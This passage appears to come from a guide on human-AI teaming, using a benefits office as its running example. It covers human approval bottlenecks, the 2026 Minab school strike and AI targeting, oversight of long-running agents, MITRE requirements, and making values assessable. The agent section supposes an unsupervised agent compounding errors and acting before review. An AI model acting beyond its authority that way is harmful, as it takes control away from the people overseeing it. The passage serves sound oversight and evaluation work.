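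This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for the method. The people who invented it were on the winning team, nobody tested the same team without the table, and Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have built the same features without it. The table also takes much more work than the other two methods, and the team has to revise it as the design changes. A sensible compromise would be to use Fitts's comparison and the levels for a first draft, then analyse interdependence for the tasks where a mistake would do the most harm.

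### Should a person approve everything?

Many organisations skip this analysis and decide that the machine will propose and a person will approve. Singh calls this the "human approver architecture" and distinguishes it from the policy behind it. For example, a policy might require a human to have supervisory authority over any AI decision to use deadly force. Having a person approve each plan before the AI carries it out is only one way to implement that policy.

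Cars already divide the work in several ways. A lane-departure system only warns the driver. With adaptive cruise control, the driver hands over part of the task. Automatic emergency braking works without the driver's approval, because waiting for it would leave too little time to avoid a crash.

Approval gives a person control only if she can understand the decision, compare it with what she knows, and refuse it before it takes effect. This takes time. Suppose the caseworker used to handle 40 claims a day at ten minutes each, and her managers expect 120 now that she has the aid. She now has three minutes and twenty seconds per claim, so she can either check a third of them properly or rush through them all. At 2,000 claims a day she would have 12 seconds for each, and her approval of a claim would be little evidence that she had checked it. If decisions arrive faster than she can review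 them, either a queue builds up or she approves claims she has not read.

Bara (2026) describes the same problem in office work in *HAIF*, a framework for teams that mix people and AI. An AI system can write a 20-page report in seconds, but checking it takes hours, and teams tend to leave too little time for this. Polished writing also tends to get less scrutiny, though it needs more. The people best able to check it are often the skilled staff whose workload the organisation bought the system to reduce. Bara has not yet tested the framework in the field, so this diagnosis is plausible but not based on measurements.

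Giving the caseworker less to do does not solve the problem either. Suppose the aid is right 99 times in 100 and the office sends her only a few claims an hour. She has plenty of time, but her attention and skill are likely to fade, as Bainbridge warned, and she may miss the one case the aid gets wrong. Her workload has to fall between the two extremes, and the office can find the right level only by measuring it.

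For fast or routine decisions, a person can have more control by setting limits in advance than by clicking "approve". The office might let the aid pay small renewals where nothing has changed, send every other claim to a caseworker, and have an analyst recheck a random 50 of the automatic payments each week. The caseworker would then have time to read the claims that reach her. The office would also have to admit that no person decides the small renewals, and that its head answers for them. Some people will find this unacceptable for decisions about income, though no person really decides the small renewals either if a caseworker has only 12 seconds for each claim.

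### The dispute over AI in targeting

The limits of human approval became a public issue in the United States in 2026. On 28 February, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab. The strike killed at least 168 people, over 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026).

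US forces were using the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The system combines satellite, drone and intelligence data and proposes targets and weapons. According to Military Times, it includes Anthropic's AI model Claude, which ranks targets and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

The Pentagon says people remain in charge. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions" (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, 2026). Officials also argue that the speed of AI tools is valuable. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said in a video quoted in *Question for Hegseth* (Common Dreams, 2026) that the tools sift vast amounts of data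 in seconds, so leaders can make better decisions faster than the enemy can react. Exercises offer some support for this. The magazine Aerospace America describes one at Nellis Air Force Base that the Air Force used to demonstrate operators making faster and more accurate decisions with AI help.

Critics doubt that a person can exercise much judgment at that pace. In March, over 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether and when people review the AI's output, and whether anyone had verified the school as a target. Witnesses told Congress at a September hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Lawyers who spoke to Lyngaas said the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where AI can be used in the process. Anthropic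 had insisted on some limits on the use of its technology, which led to a legal battle with the Pentagon.

It is unclear whether AI was at fault in the strike. Former military officials blamed people, saying staff had given Maven outdated data. CNN's sources said Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence. The school building had been inside the perimeter of the neighbouring naval base until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. A slower process that used the same records could have led to the same mistake.

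The stale data does not clear the human approval step, though, because by 2026 the school had its own website, which somebody with time to look could have found. US forces hit over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or more than one every 90 seconds. That rate doesn't show how long anybody spent on each target, since many people were working in parallel and planners may have chosen some targets long before, but it does make it reasonable to ask how much checking there was. An approver who reads a justification drafted by the same system that ranked the target also lacks an independent check on that ranking.

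The two sides are largely addressing different questions. Hegseth's statement says who had the authority, while the House Democrats asked whether anyone had the time and information to verify the target, and whether anyone did. A human could have decided on a strike that nobody was able to check. The benefits office has the same weakness on a much smaller scale, because its caseworker approves recommendations based on records that another team keeps. In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) want members to ask the department how it uses AI for targeting and what protects civilians from harm. An allocation table for the targeting process would provide much of that information.

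### Agents that work for hours or in large numbers

The benefits aid makes one recommendation at a time, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps before anybody sees a result. Suppose the office replaces the aid with an agent that works overnight, writing to employers, correcting records and drafting decisions. In the morning the caseworker finds 300 drafts. If the agent confused two people with the same name at nine in the evening, many of its later steps depend on that mistake, yet the final draft may look sound. The agent will already have sent some letters, so rejecting the draft won't undo the damage.

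The allocation table therefore needs a row for each kind of step. In the authority column, the office has to specify which records the agent may change, whom it may contact, and when it must stop and ask. Running 20 agents makes this harder, because they can pass errors to one another and may all need an answer from the same caseworker.

*Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell’Anna and colleagues, 2026) offers 24 guidelines for teams of people and agents built on large language models. Each guideline addresses one or more of four parties: the agent, the person working with it, the team's designer, and the organisation around them. The guidelines cover the work from setting up the team to documenting what it learned. For example, the parties should break the task down together, the agent's work should be visible while it is in progress, someone should correct agents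 that stray from the team's goals, and the organisation should audit the team periodically.

The guidelines began with a workshop where 15 researchers watched a video of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on the web. The researchers wanted agents to ask when unsure, but one remarked that nobody wants an explanation for every click. They also thought an agent should not be allowed to go ahead with payments or changes to files. That would rule out much of what the benefits office's agent does overnight, unless a person approved those steps.

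Yurrita and colleagues then drew 481 recommendations from 93 studies of people working with language models, and condensed all this into 27 guidelines. Ten more experts tried these out on imagined failures involving a coding, legal, travel or health assistant. Their comments led to some useful changes:

- The experts worried that an agent's explanations could encourage over-reliance, so "provide explanations" became "provide information" in the guideline about verifying output.
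- They thought one guideline was too demanding for ordinary users, even with training, so it moved to the team's designer.
- They found several guidelines repetitive, and merging these brought the total down to 24.

The experts found the guidelines relevant to the coding and legal assistants but doubted their relevance to the travel and health ones, which consumers use briefly. One asked, "Who is the team here?" A benefits office is a workplace, so the guidelines should suit its staff better than its claimants.

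The evidence for the guidelines is limited. All 25 experts worked at academic institutions, and the second group judged whether the guidelines were clear and relevant, not whether teams that follow them make fewer mistakes. Yurrita and colleagues call the guidelines a starting point that needs testing in real organisations. They note that current systems mostly rely on fixed workflows and roles, which makes the flexible teamwork they recommend hard to build. One expert doubted that a database of failures would work in practice, because people tend to write bad documentation.

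Flexible roles also make it harder to say who is responsible for what. Lou and colleagues think teams need both clearly specified roles and the freedom to change them. The benefits office's table should therefore record who may change the agent's role, and the agent's log should record when it changed. Bara adds two rules that would help: every AI output has a named human owner, and an agent gains or loses autonomy according to measurable criteria agreed in advance. The office would have to name the owner before the agent starts the overnight batch, and limit the batch to the number of drafts the owner can read the next day.

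## Turning a principle into items that can be checked

In the benefits office's allocation table, the caseworker can explain a decision "if she can see what the recommendation rested on". A tester cannot check that yet, because nobody has specified what she must see, how quickly she must see it, or how to tell whether she has understood it. A principle such as "the system is aligned with our values" is even less specific.

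An assessable checklist item names a behaviour, the evidence for it, a threshold and the person who judges. MITRE's *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, which McDermott and colleagues completed in December 2018, is probably the most detailed published procedure for producing most of what such an item needs. McDermott, Walker and colleagues explain in a companion paper, *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, that the people acquiring military systems were not systematically using research on how operators work with automation. MITRE therefore rewrote the findings as requirements, hoping to make them easier to use. McDermott and colleagues searched the literature in 2016 and 2017, so the guide does not cover AI agents built on large language models.

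### MITRE's ten themes

The table gives the guide's ten themes, with an example of each for the benefits aid.

| Theme | What it requires | For the benefits aid |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | People can see what the machine is doing and what its advice rests on. | The caseworker can open the earnings record that led to "refer". |
| Predictability | People can tell what the machine will do next and how the situation may develop. | She knows which kinds of mismatch lead to a referral. |
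| Directing attention | The machine points out important changes and problems in time for people to act. | The aid flags an address record that is over a year old. |
| Exploring the solution space | The machine offers distinct options and makes them quick to compare. | The aid suggests that one more payslip might settle the claim without a referral. |
| Adaptability | The machine recognises unexpected situations and has more than one way to handle them. | When the earnings database is down, the aid hands the claim over without a recommendation. |
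| Directability | People can redirect, stop or override the machine. | The caseworker can tell the aid to ignore a record that she knows is wrong. |
| Calibrated trust | The machine shows when people can rely on it and when they should check more. | The aid warns that it makes more mistakes with self-employed claimants. |
| Common ground | People and the machine keep each other informed of their goals and assumptions. | She records that a claimant is in hospital, and the aid stops treating his silence as suspicious. |
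| Information presentation | People can understand the information without extra work. | The screen shows the claimed and recorded earnings side by side. |
| Design process | Designers study the work, involve users and revise the design as they learn. | The designers watch caseworkers handle claims before drawing a screen. |

The themes overlap. A caseworker can hardly judge how far to trust the aid if she can't see what it is doing, and McDermott and colleagues found these two themes closely related in their interviews. They don't expect the tenth theme to come up in interviews, because it concerns how designers behave.

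### From an interview to a requirement

The procedure is to interview people who know the work, sort their remarks by theme, and write requirements. The interviewees should have done the job recently or trained others to do it. McDermott and colleagues want at least three to five people for each role, so that one or two people's experience doesn't skew the results. A system for a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager therefore needs at least nine interviews.

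Each interview lasts about 90 minutes. In the first 30, the interviewer describes the planned system and asks about the person's hardest tasks and how they use automation now. The remaining hour covers the themes with questions such as "What do you want the automation to tell you as it's working for you?" The interviewer keeps asking for specific incidents, because experts tend to talk in generalities to avoid boring people with detail.

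The guide also advises interviewers to reassure people that the system will not replace them. An interviewer should say this only if the employer has promised it. A caseworker whose managers have just raised her target from 40 claims a day to 120 may wonder whether her two colleagues will keep their jobs, since she is now expected to do the work of three people.

A larger gap for an office like this one is that the guide would not lead it to interview claimants, because they don't operate the system. The office would interview caseworkers, specialists and the records team, and would learn a good deal about what they need on their screens.

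In the second step, analysts label each remark with at most two or three themes. They also have to keep the context needed to understand it. For example, "Yes, it takes into account the terrain" is useless unless the analyst adds the question it answered, which was how a planning tool calculates movement times. McDermott and colleagues think it is usually unnecessary to check whether two analysts label a remark the same way, though formal research would measure this.

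The guide offers two routes for the third step, one of which starts from what an expert said. In interviews about an Army planning tool, one expert said, "System should provide confidence indication for recommendations." The analysts put this under calibrated trust, in a subgroup on preventing under-reliance and over-reliance. They then turned it into a user story, which is a short statement of who wants what and, usually, why. In the story, a planner wants confidence levels with the tool's recommendations, and an explanation of the data used and how the tool calculated the levels.

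The user story includes more than the expert mentioned, which was only an indication of confidence. The additions are sensible, but the team should keep the original remark on file so that, if the explanation proves expensive to build, a developer can ask whether planners need it.

A tester still couldn't use the story, because a tool that displayed invented percentages would satisfy much of it. A finished requirement, with illustrative numbers, might read: "Beside each recommended route, the tool shall show its confidence that the unit will arrive on time. In a test on 500 past movements that the tool rates at 90%, the units shall have arrived on time in 435 to 465." This covers only the first part of the story, and the data and the calculation each need their own requirement.

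The other route is to make the guide's general requirements specific. One is that operators must be able to redirect the automation's tasks. For a telescope that runs itself, McDermott and colleagues turn this into requirements that the operator can change the scan pattern and can redirect the telescope if it starts to close its dome. A tester can confirm that both controls exist, but neither requirement includes a time limit, so a dome control that took a minute to respond would pass.

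McDermott and colleagues warn that their general requirements may contradict each other, because no single system is supposed to meet them all. For example, one requirement is that the automation shall not remove the operator from the command role, while the design advice is to consider giving automation the final authority over some time-critical decisions. Each makes sense for some systems, but a team that copied the whole list into a contract would be asking for both at once.

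The second warning is that one requirement may combine several demands. One sentence on observability covers the automation's goals, status, actions, progress, processes, difficulties and responsibilities. If the screen shows only six of these seven, an assessor can't accurately answer yes or no. The guide tells engineers to pick the ones that matter for their system and write a separate requirement for each.

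Some entries would be hard to test even on their own. One requires the automation to be predictable "under all circumstances", and no tester can try them all. The guide is therefore most useful as a source of first drafts. It gives a team good reasons and a source for each requirement, but the team has to supply most of the thresholds.

### Making "aligned with our values" assessable

If the head of the benefits office wants the checklist to include "the system is aligned with our values", somebody has to answer seven questions before an assessor can use that item: whose values are meant, which value is being checked, what behaviour would show it, what evidence is needed, what threshold the system must meet, who judges, and what happens if it fails.

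The first question is who "our" refers to. The head of the office may care most about catching invalid claims, the caseworkers about having time to decide properly, and the claimants about getting their money. The city of Amsterdam faced this question when it developed Smart Check, an algorithm that picked out welfare applications for further investigation. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes how a citizen council on work and income contributed to the algorithm's design and use. The benefits office could consult a panel of claimants in the same way, which would also fill the gap in MITRE's interviews.

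A method from the social sciences helps with the next two questions. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people evaluating AI should separate four levels. The first is the background concept, with all the meanings people attach to it. The second is an explicit definition, which connects the concept to observable things. The third is the measurement instruments, such as scoring rules and instructions to assessors, and the fourth is the measurements. AI researchers often skip the explicit definition. For instance, two well-known tests for stereotyping in language models used only a broad definition of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers had to rely on their own.

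Fairness shows why the definition matters. Suppose the office handles 1,000 claims from each of two groups, and 100 claims are invalid in the first group and 200 in the second. In each group, the office refers 80% of the invalid claims and wrongly refers 10% of the valid ones.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid claims referred | 80 of 100 | 160 of 200 |
| Valid claims referred | 90 of 900 | 80 of 800 |
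| Share of referred claims that are invalid | 80 of 170 (47%) | 160 of 240 (67%) |

A claimant with a valid claim runs the same risk of a wrongful referral in either group, so the office looks fair to her. But a specialist has much better grounds for suspicion when a referral comes from the second group. The office therefore fails a definition of fairness that requires a referral to be equally strong evidence in both groups.

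The same conflict arose over COMPAS, a system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, recount that investigators found it wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Researchers then showed that a system like COMPAS cannot satisfy both definitions of fairness when the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides disagreed about values, and that debating in mathematical terms hid this from the people most affected.

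The benefits office has to choose too. The items below use the risk to people with valid claims, because they wait weeks for money the office owes them. The thresholds are illustrative.

| | Contesting a decision | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Whose values? | The claimants', as their panel expressed them | The claimants', and those in the anti-discrimination law that binds the office |
| Which value? | People can get a wrong decision put right. | People with valid claims run the same risk of a wrongful referral, wherever they were born. |
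| What behaviour? | When a claimant contests a wrongful referral, the office reverses it within ten working days. | The office refers valid claims from people born abroad and people born in the country at the same rate. |
| What evidence? | An outside specialist re-decides contested referrals, chosen at random, without seeing how the office's review ended. She continues until she has found 50 wrongful ones. | The outcomes of at least 1,770 valid claims from each group |
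| What threshold? | The office had reversed at least 45 of the 50 in time. | A two-sided test at the 5% level finds no difference. |
| Who judges? | The outside specialist | An auditor who does not report to the head of the office |
| What follows from failure? | Caseworkers may not refer claims on the aid's advice until the office passes with a new sample. | The head of the office switches the aid off until an analyst has found the cause. |

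Both items measure what happens to claimants, regardless of whether the aid or a caseworker caused it. If an item fails, the office will need its records of the aid's recommendations to find out which one was responsible.

### The item on contesting a decision

The evidence for this item takes a lot of work to collect, so a manager might suggest a figure the office already has, such as the share of decisions upheld on review. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used a similar measure. Claimants who dispute a benefit decision must first ask the department to reconsider it. Disability Rights UK's *DWP has 80% targets for refusing benefit reconsiderations* (2017) reported that one of the department's performance indicators was to uphold 80% of original decisions, and that the department had refused 87.5% of requests in 2016–17.

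Critics took this figure as a target for turning people away. The minister, Buscombe (2018), said in *Social Security Benefits* that it had never been one, and that the department had used it only to spot areas where the quality of first decisions might be too low. She said the department had stopped using it because of the confusion.

Even if the department meant exactly what she said, the figure was a poor measure. A high figure could mean that the first decisions were good or, equally, that reviewers approved whatever they received. According to Disability Rights UK's *Victory for claimants as Government agrees to reform PIP & ESA process*, a parliamentary committee had heard that reviewers "rubber stamp" the original decision. The item in the table distinguishes the two cases because the specialist decides for herself which referrals were wrong. It also gives reviewers no reason to uphold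 or reverse any particular share of decisions.

### How many claims the equal-treatment item needs

Suppose the office wrongly refers 10% of valid claims from people born in the country and 13% from people born abroad. That would mean 30 more people in every 1,000 waiting weeks for money they are entitled to. In a small sample, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size or hide it. The standard formula for the number of valid claims needed in each group is:

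n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.10 and 0.13. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test, which finds a difference one time in 20 when there is none. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, so the test detects a real gap of this size four times in five. The calculation is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1131) ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,770 claims per group.

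If the office decides 400 claims a week and a tenth come from people born abroad, it would need 44 weeks to collect 1,770 from them, even if every claim were valid. If it counted all the claims from the larger group, which has nine times as many, it would need only about 1,070 from the smaller group, which would take 27 weeks. Finding a one-point gap, between 10% and 11%, would take about 14,750 claims from each group, or roughly seven years. The office should therefore state that the three-point threshold is based partly on a judgment about harm and partly on the limited number of claims.

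The item needs its minimum sample size. With only 200 valid claims from each group, the test would detect a true three-point gap about 16% of the time. An item worded as "there is no significant difference between groups" would therefore be easier to pass if the office counted fewer claims. When the sample is too small, the auditor should record "not known" rather than a pass.

A cautious office could reverse the burden of proof and pass the aid only if the data rule out a gap of three points. With 1,770 claims in each group and rates near 10%, the observed gap would have to be below about one point. This seems the better rule for decisions about people's income, though an aid with no real gap would sometimes fail by chance.

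An organisation cannot answer the equal-treatment item if it has never tested its model for bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives two examples. Rotterdam told the reporters that it had never run code to test whether its fraud-detection model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency, CNAF, said it had never audited its own fraud-detection model for bias.

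### When the item misses the value

Jacobs and Wallach use the term "construct" for something that can't be observed directly, such as fairness or a teacher's effectiveness. People have to infer a construct from things they can observe, and each inference rests on assumptions. They can check those assumptions by testing whether the measurement is reliable and valid. A measurement is reliable if it gives similar results when the construct hasn't changed, and valid if its results are meaningful and useful as measurements of the construct.

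Their example of poor reliability is another benefits system, Britain's Universal Credit, which calculated a claimant's monthly income over a period that began when he submitted his claim. If he was paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April, both payments could fall in one period, and the system would then treat him as earning £2,000 a month and reduce his benefit. The developers could have found the problem by running the same claim with different starting dates. The benefits office should run this test on its aid, which also relies on earnings records.

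Validity is harder to establish, and Jacobs and Wallach insist that it is a matter of degree, so nobody can tick it off. They describe seven kinds of evidence for it, and the equal-treatment item could use all of them:

- Face validity: do the results look plausible to people who know the office?
- Content validity: does wrongful referral capture what people mean by equal treatment, and nothing else?
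- Convergent validity: do the results agree with another sound measurement, such as an outside review of complaints about discrimination?
- Discriminant validity: could the item be picking up something else, such as which caseworkers were on duty?
- Predictive validity: do the results help to predict related things that the item leaves out, such as which claimants fall behind with the rent?
- Hypothesis validity: do they support what people already have good reason to believe, for instance that out-of-date records lead to more wrongful referrals?
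- Consequential validity: what happens to people once the office starts using the item?

Both items are weakest in content validity. A claimant can be treated unequally without being referred, if a caseworker asks her for more documents or takes longer to pay her. The item on contesting covers only people who contest, so it misses claimants who never learned that they could. The office could telephone 50 people whose claims it referred and ask whether they knew how to object. That question would be a separate item, for the same reason that MITRE's bundled requirements need splitting.

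A less obvious flaw in the equal-treatment item is that it depends on knowing which claims were valid, and for referred claims the office's own specialists decide that. Suppose there are 1,770 valid claims from people born abroad, and the office refers 13% of them, or 230. The specialists then wrongly reject 58 of those because foreign employers were slow to send papers. The records now show 172 wrongful referrals among 1,712 valid claims, which is 10%. The gap disappears from the figures because the 58 people who were wrongly referred and then wrongly rejected are no longer counted as having valid claims.

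COMPAS has a similar problem, since it counts arrests as though they were crimes. Jacobs and Wallach's clearest case is in US healthcare, where models chose patients for extra help by predicting what their care would cost. Black patients often had less access to care, so they had lower costs for the same needs. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. The developers had measured cost accurately, but they should have measured need. The remedy for the benefits office is to have outside specialists recheck a random sample of the claims its own specialists rejected, along with some that caseworkers paid.

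Wallach and colleagues add that an item which works in one setting may fail in another, so assessors have to examine it again each time. Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check shows that the system being assessed also needs to be examined again. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the algorithm used 15 data points, an employee checked the applications it selected, and the city analysed its bias on characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the algorithm showed bias in testing and the city revised it. The city then measured bias again in a live pilot, found that some biases remained, including one against women, and scrapped the system.

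Practice elsewhere seems to be changing slowly. In August 2026, *Measurement Without Validity*, a paper on evaluating AI agents, still reported that AI evaluators had paid limited attention to whether their instruments measure what they claim to. Jacobs and Wallach admit that checking takes time, and Wallach and colleagues admit that nobody can say exactly how much validity is enough, though they want a higher standard where the stakes are high. A small office could reasonably begin with content validity and the recheck of rejected claims, since that is where its items are most likely to go wrong.

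### When people disagree about the value

Whoever writes a checklist item has to choose one meaning of the principle, and some people's interpretations will be left out. Raschid, in *C-Accel Track Recommendation*, reports that many participants in a 2022 workshop on designing ethical AI doubted that more sets of principles would help. This was partly because a system can be ethical by one set and unethical by another, and partly because different groups within one organisation had interpreted the same principle in meaningfully different ways.

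Wallach and colleagues reply that separating the definition from the instrument at least lets more people join the argument. A claimant with no training in statistics can say whether "the same risk of a wrongful referral" is what she means by fair treatment, but she would have much more trouble objecting to scoring code. In their work on measuring demeaning language, the researchers might learn from members of the groups concerned about examples they had missed, such as calling disabled people "inspirational".

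This makes the disagreement visible without settling it. The Pulitzer Center describes one person who saw Smart Check as progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system, and another who saw a risk to claimants' rights that no technical change could fix. No wording of the equal-treatment item would satisfy someone who thinks the office should not use an algorithm to select claimants for investigation, and an assessor can't resolve that objection by measuring how well the algorithm works. The office should record who chose the definition, which alternatives they rejected, and who objected.

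### When teams work to pass the item

The third loss happens after the item is in use, because a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim for it (Goodhart's law). US school districts, for example, measured teachers' effectiveness by changes in their pupils' test scores. Jacobs and Wallach describe how this encouraged teachers to "teach to the test".

The benefits office could pass its equal-treatment item without helping anyone. If it wrongly refers 13% of valid claims from one group and 10% from the other, it can close the gap by referring more people in the second group. It could also stop referring anyone, which would make both rates zero and let every invalid claim through. The item on contesting can be gamed too, because a reviewer who reversed every referral would easily reach 45 out of 50.

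The usual defence against gaming is to pair items so that cheating on one shows up in another. The office could add items requiring that its overall rate of wrongful referral not rise and that it still detect most of the invalid claims in an outside sample. For reviews, the outside specialist could also count how many sound referrals the office reversed. It helps if the auditor chooses the sample and the office doesn't know in advance which claims are in it. Gaming is still possible with these measures, but they make doing the work properly a relatively easy way to pass.

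Raschid's workshop report takes the objection further, arguing that many important values, such as "be honest" and "help others", cannot become precise performance standards because what they require depends on the situation. The report recommends that teams address values early in design, since focusing on later tests may lead them to optimise for the tests.

The point about timing is right, but an item can be useful without capturing the whole of a value. If the office fails to reverse 20 of 50 wrongful referrals, claimants can't rely on having a wrong decision corrected, whatever else the value includes. A pass supports only the much weaker conclusion that the office doesn't fail in this particular way. An assessor can truthfully write "passed the two items on contesting and equal treatment", but "aligned with our values" would again be a claim that nobody could check.

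### Yes/no, graded and open items

Both worked items have yes-or-no answers. This suits the decision, since the head of the office either leaves the aid on or switches it off. Such answers are also quick to give and easy to compare between offices. Without a threshold, an office could get a yes to "Can claimants contest a decision?" just by providing a postal address. But with a threshold of 45 reversals out of 50, an office with 44 fails, though the difference could easily be luck, so the assessor should always report the number beside the answer.

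A graded item records how well something works, which is helpful for tracking progress or comparing two designs. The trouble is that one assessor's "medium" may be another's "high". MITRE's own evaluation form has this problem, because it asks people to rate each theme as high, medium or low without saying what the ratings mean. A description of each grade makes the scale much more dependable. For the letter that tells a claimant about a referral, the office could use these:

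| Grade | The letter |
|---|---|
| 0 | gives no reason |
| 1 | gives a general reason, such as "we need to check your earnings" |
| 2 | names the record that caused the referral |
| 3 | also explains how to correct the record |

Two assessors can grade the same 30 letters separately and compare results before grading the rest. If they often disagree, the descriptions need more work. For the same reason, Wallach and colleagues recommend pilot studies and instructions that include examples and counterexamples. Averaging grades across different items is risky, because a high grade for clear letters could offset a low one for reversing mistakes.

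Open items are questions answered with a description, such as "What happened the last time you disagreed with the aid?" They can reveal problems that nobody thought to put on the list. For example, a caseworker might answer that she has stopped disagreeing because the form for overriding the aid takes longer to complete than the claim takes to process. A yes/no item about whether an override exists would not have revealed that. However, answers to open items are hard to compare and depend on how much the person remembers and is willing to say.

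It makes sense for the office to start with open questions, while it is still finding out what can go wrong, and then write yes/no items for failures serious enough to stop the aid. Graded items are useful for what it wants to improve in the meantime. At least one open question should stay on the list permanently. The caseworker's remark about the override form could then become an item limiting how many seconds an override may take.

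## Measuring how people and the machine perform together

Suppose the benefits office adds this item to its checklist: "When the aid makes a wrong recommendation, caseworkers catch it at least half the time." The supplier's accuracy figures can't show whether this is true, because they measure only how often the aid is wrong, not how caseworkers respond. The evidence has to come from caseworkers using the aid on claims for which someone else has already established the right answer.

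According to Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, testing has focused on the technology's performance and reliability. It has neglected how the technology fits with its operators, though that fit may change the results.

The National Academies committee also distinguishes a measure, which is a scale, from a metric, which is the threshold on that scale that counts as good enough. In the office's item, the share of errors caught is the measure and catching half is the metric. Many lists of "metrics" contain only scales, so an assessor should check whether a list includes any thresholds.

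### Thirteen concepts in three stages

The CDAO's 2024 guidance groups 13 concepts for testers to consider into three stages: observe, decide and act. In the benefits office, the caseworker observes by reading the claim and the recommendation, decides whether to pay or refer, and acts by entering her decision.

The stages help a tester find where a mistake began. Suppose the aid recommends a referral because of an out-of-date address, and the caseworker lets it through. She may not have seen the date on the record. She may have seen it and assumed the aid had allowed for it. Or she may have known the recommendation was wrong and given up on the override form. The claimant waits for weeks in each case, but the office would need a clearer screen in the first, better training in the second and a shorter form in the third.

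Five of the concepts bear most directly on whether caseworkers catch errors. The table's definitions of situational awareness, trust and workload follow IDA's *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021).

| Concept | Definition | A failure in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Mental model | A person's working idea of how the system behaves, which she uses to predict what it will do | The caseworker thinks the aid reads the claimant's covering letter. It compares only figures and addresses. |
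| Awareness of limits | Knowing the conditions in which the system becomes unreliable | She accepts the aid's advice on a self-employed plumber as readily as on a salaried nurse, though it makes far more mistakes with the self-employed. |
| Situational awareness | Noticing what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next | Referrals have doubled since the records team loaded a faulty file at noon, and she hasn't noticed. |
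| Trust | The attitude that the system will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose | After one embarrassing mistake by the aid, she ignores all its referrals. |
| Workload | The share of her mental and physical resources that the work demands | At 120 claims a day, she stops opening the earnings records. |

A tester can measure a mental model with a prediction task. The caseworker sees 20 claims without the aid's recommendations and predicts what the aid will recommend for each. The tester counts how often she is right. If the aid recommends "pay" for 16 of the 20, she could score 80% by answering "pay" every time, so the set should contain ten claims the aid recommends paying and ten it does not. The National Academies committee lists other methods, such as asking people to think aloud while they work or to explain how the system reaches its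 answers. These take longer to analyse, but they can reveal beliefs that a prediction score would not identify, such as the one about the covering letter.

Caseworkers' awareness of the aid's limits needs a separate test, because a caseworker can predict the aid's behavior well on ordinary claims without knowing where it fails. The tester can mix in claims from groups where the aid is known to do badly and ask the caseworker which recommendations she would check before accepting. She should choose to check more often in groups where the aid makes more errors. This tests only her awareness of known limits. The committee warns that machine-learning systems can struggle with data only slightly different from their training data, so the aid probably has weaknesses that neither the caseworker nor the tester knows about.

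To measure situational awareness, testers often use the situation awareness global assessment technique. They pause a simulation without warning, hide the screens and ask questions that match the three parts of the definition. In the benefits office these might be "How many of the last ten claims did the aid refer?", "Why has the number gone up?" and "What will the specialists' queue look like by Friday?" The testers then check the answers against the log. Pausing real work this way would be disruptive, so the technique suits a training room better than a live office.

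Testers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. The caseworker rates statements such as "I can depend on the aid" from 1 to 7, and the tester averages the ratings. The National Academies committee found many competing questionnaires with different statements and scales, and concluded that researchers still had to establish how reliable and valid they are. Testers therefore can't compare average scores from different questionnaires.

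The aim is calibrated trust, so a higher trust score isn't necessarily better. It helps to ask about different kinds of claim separately. If the aid is right on 95% of salaried claims but only 60% of self-employed ones, a caseworker who rates her trust at 6 for both is poorly calibrated.

Workload scales are more mature. The best known is NASA-TLX, on which people separately rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. The US Air Force's ARWES scale has only one item, so a tester can repeat it every half-hour and save the longer scale for the end of the shift. Testers often reduce NASA-TLX to one average, but in desk work, low physical demand will pull that average down even when time pressure is severe. Time pressure is probably the rating that matters most to an office that has tripled its caseworkers' targets.

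### Why a survey alone misleads

The guidance combines observed behaviour, surveys and interviews because each has gaps that the others can fill. Surveys are cheap and can reach every caseworker, but they record what people think and feel, which may differ from what they do. *From Accuracy to Readiness* (Min Hun Lee, 2026), a proposal for measuring human-AI decision-making, reports that trust ratings consistently match behaviour poorly. People who say they distrust a system may follow it anyway when they are short of time or think their employer expects it, while others report high trust but ignore the advice in the cases that matter most.

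Workload ratings are similarly ambiguous. If caseworkers say the job has become easier since the aid arrived, the aid may be saving them effort, or they may have stopped checking its output. Only the second should worry the office, and a log of which records the caseworkers opened would help distinguish the two.

Logs can also be misread. A caseworker who accepts a correct recommendation after four seconds may have accepted it blindly, or she may have handled the same claimant last month and already known the answer. The log also doesn't show why she rarely overrides the aid, whereas in an interview she might quickly give the override form as the reason. But people are not always aware of their own habits, and few will volunteer to a tester that they approve claims without reading them.

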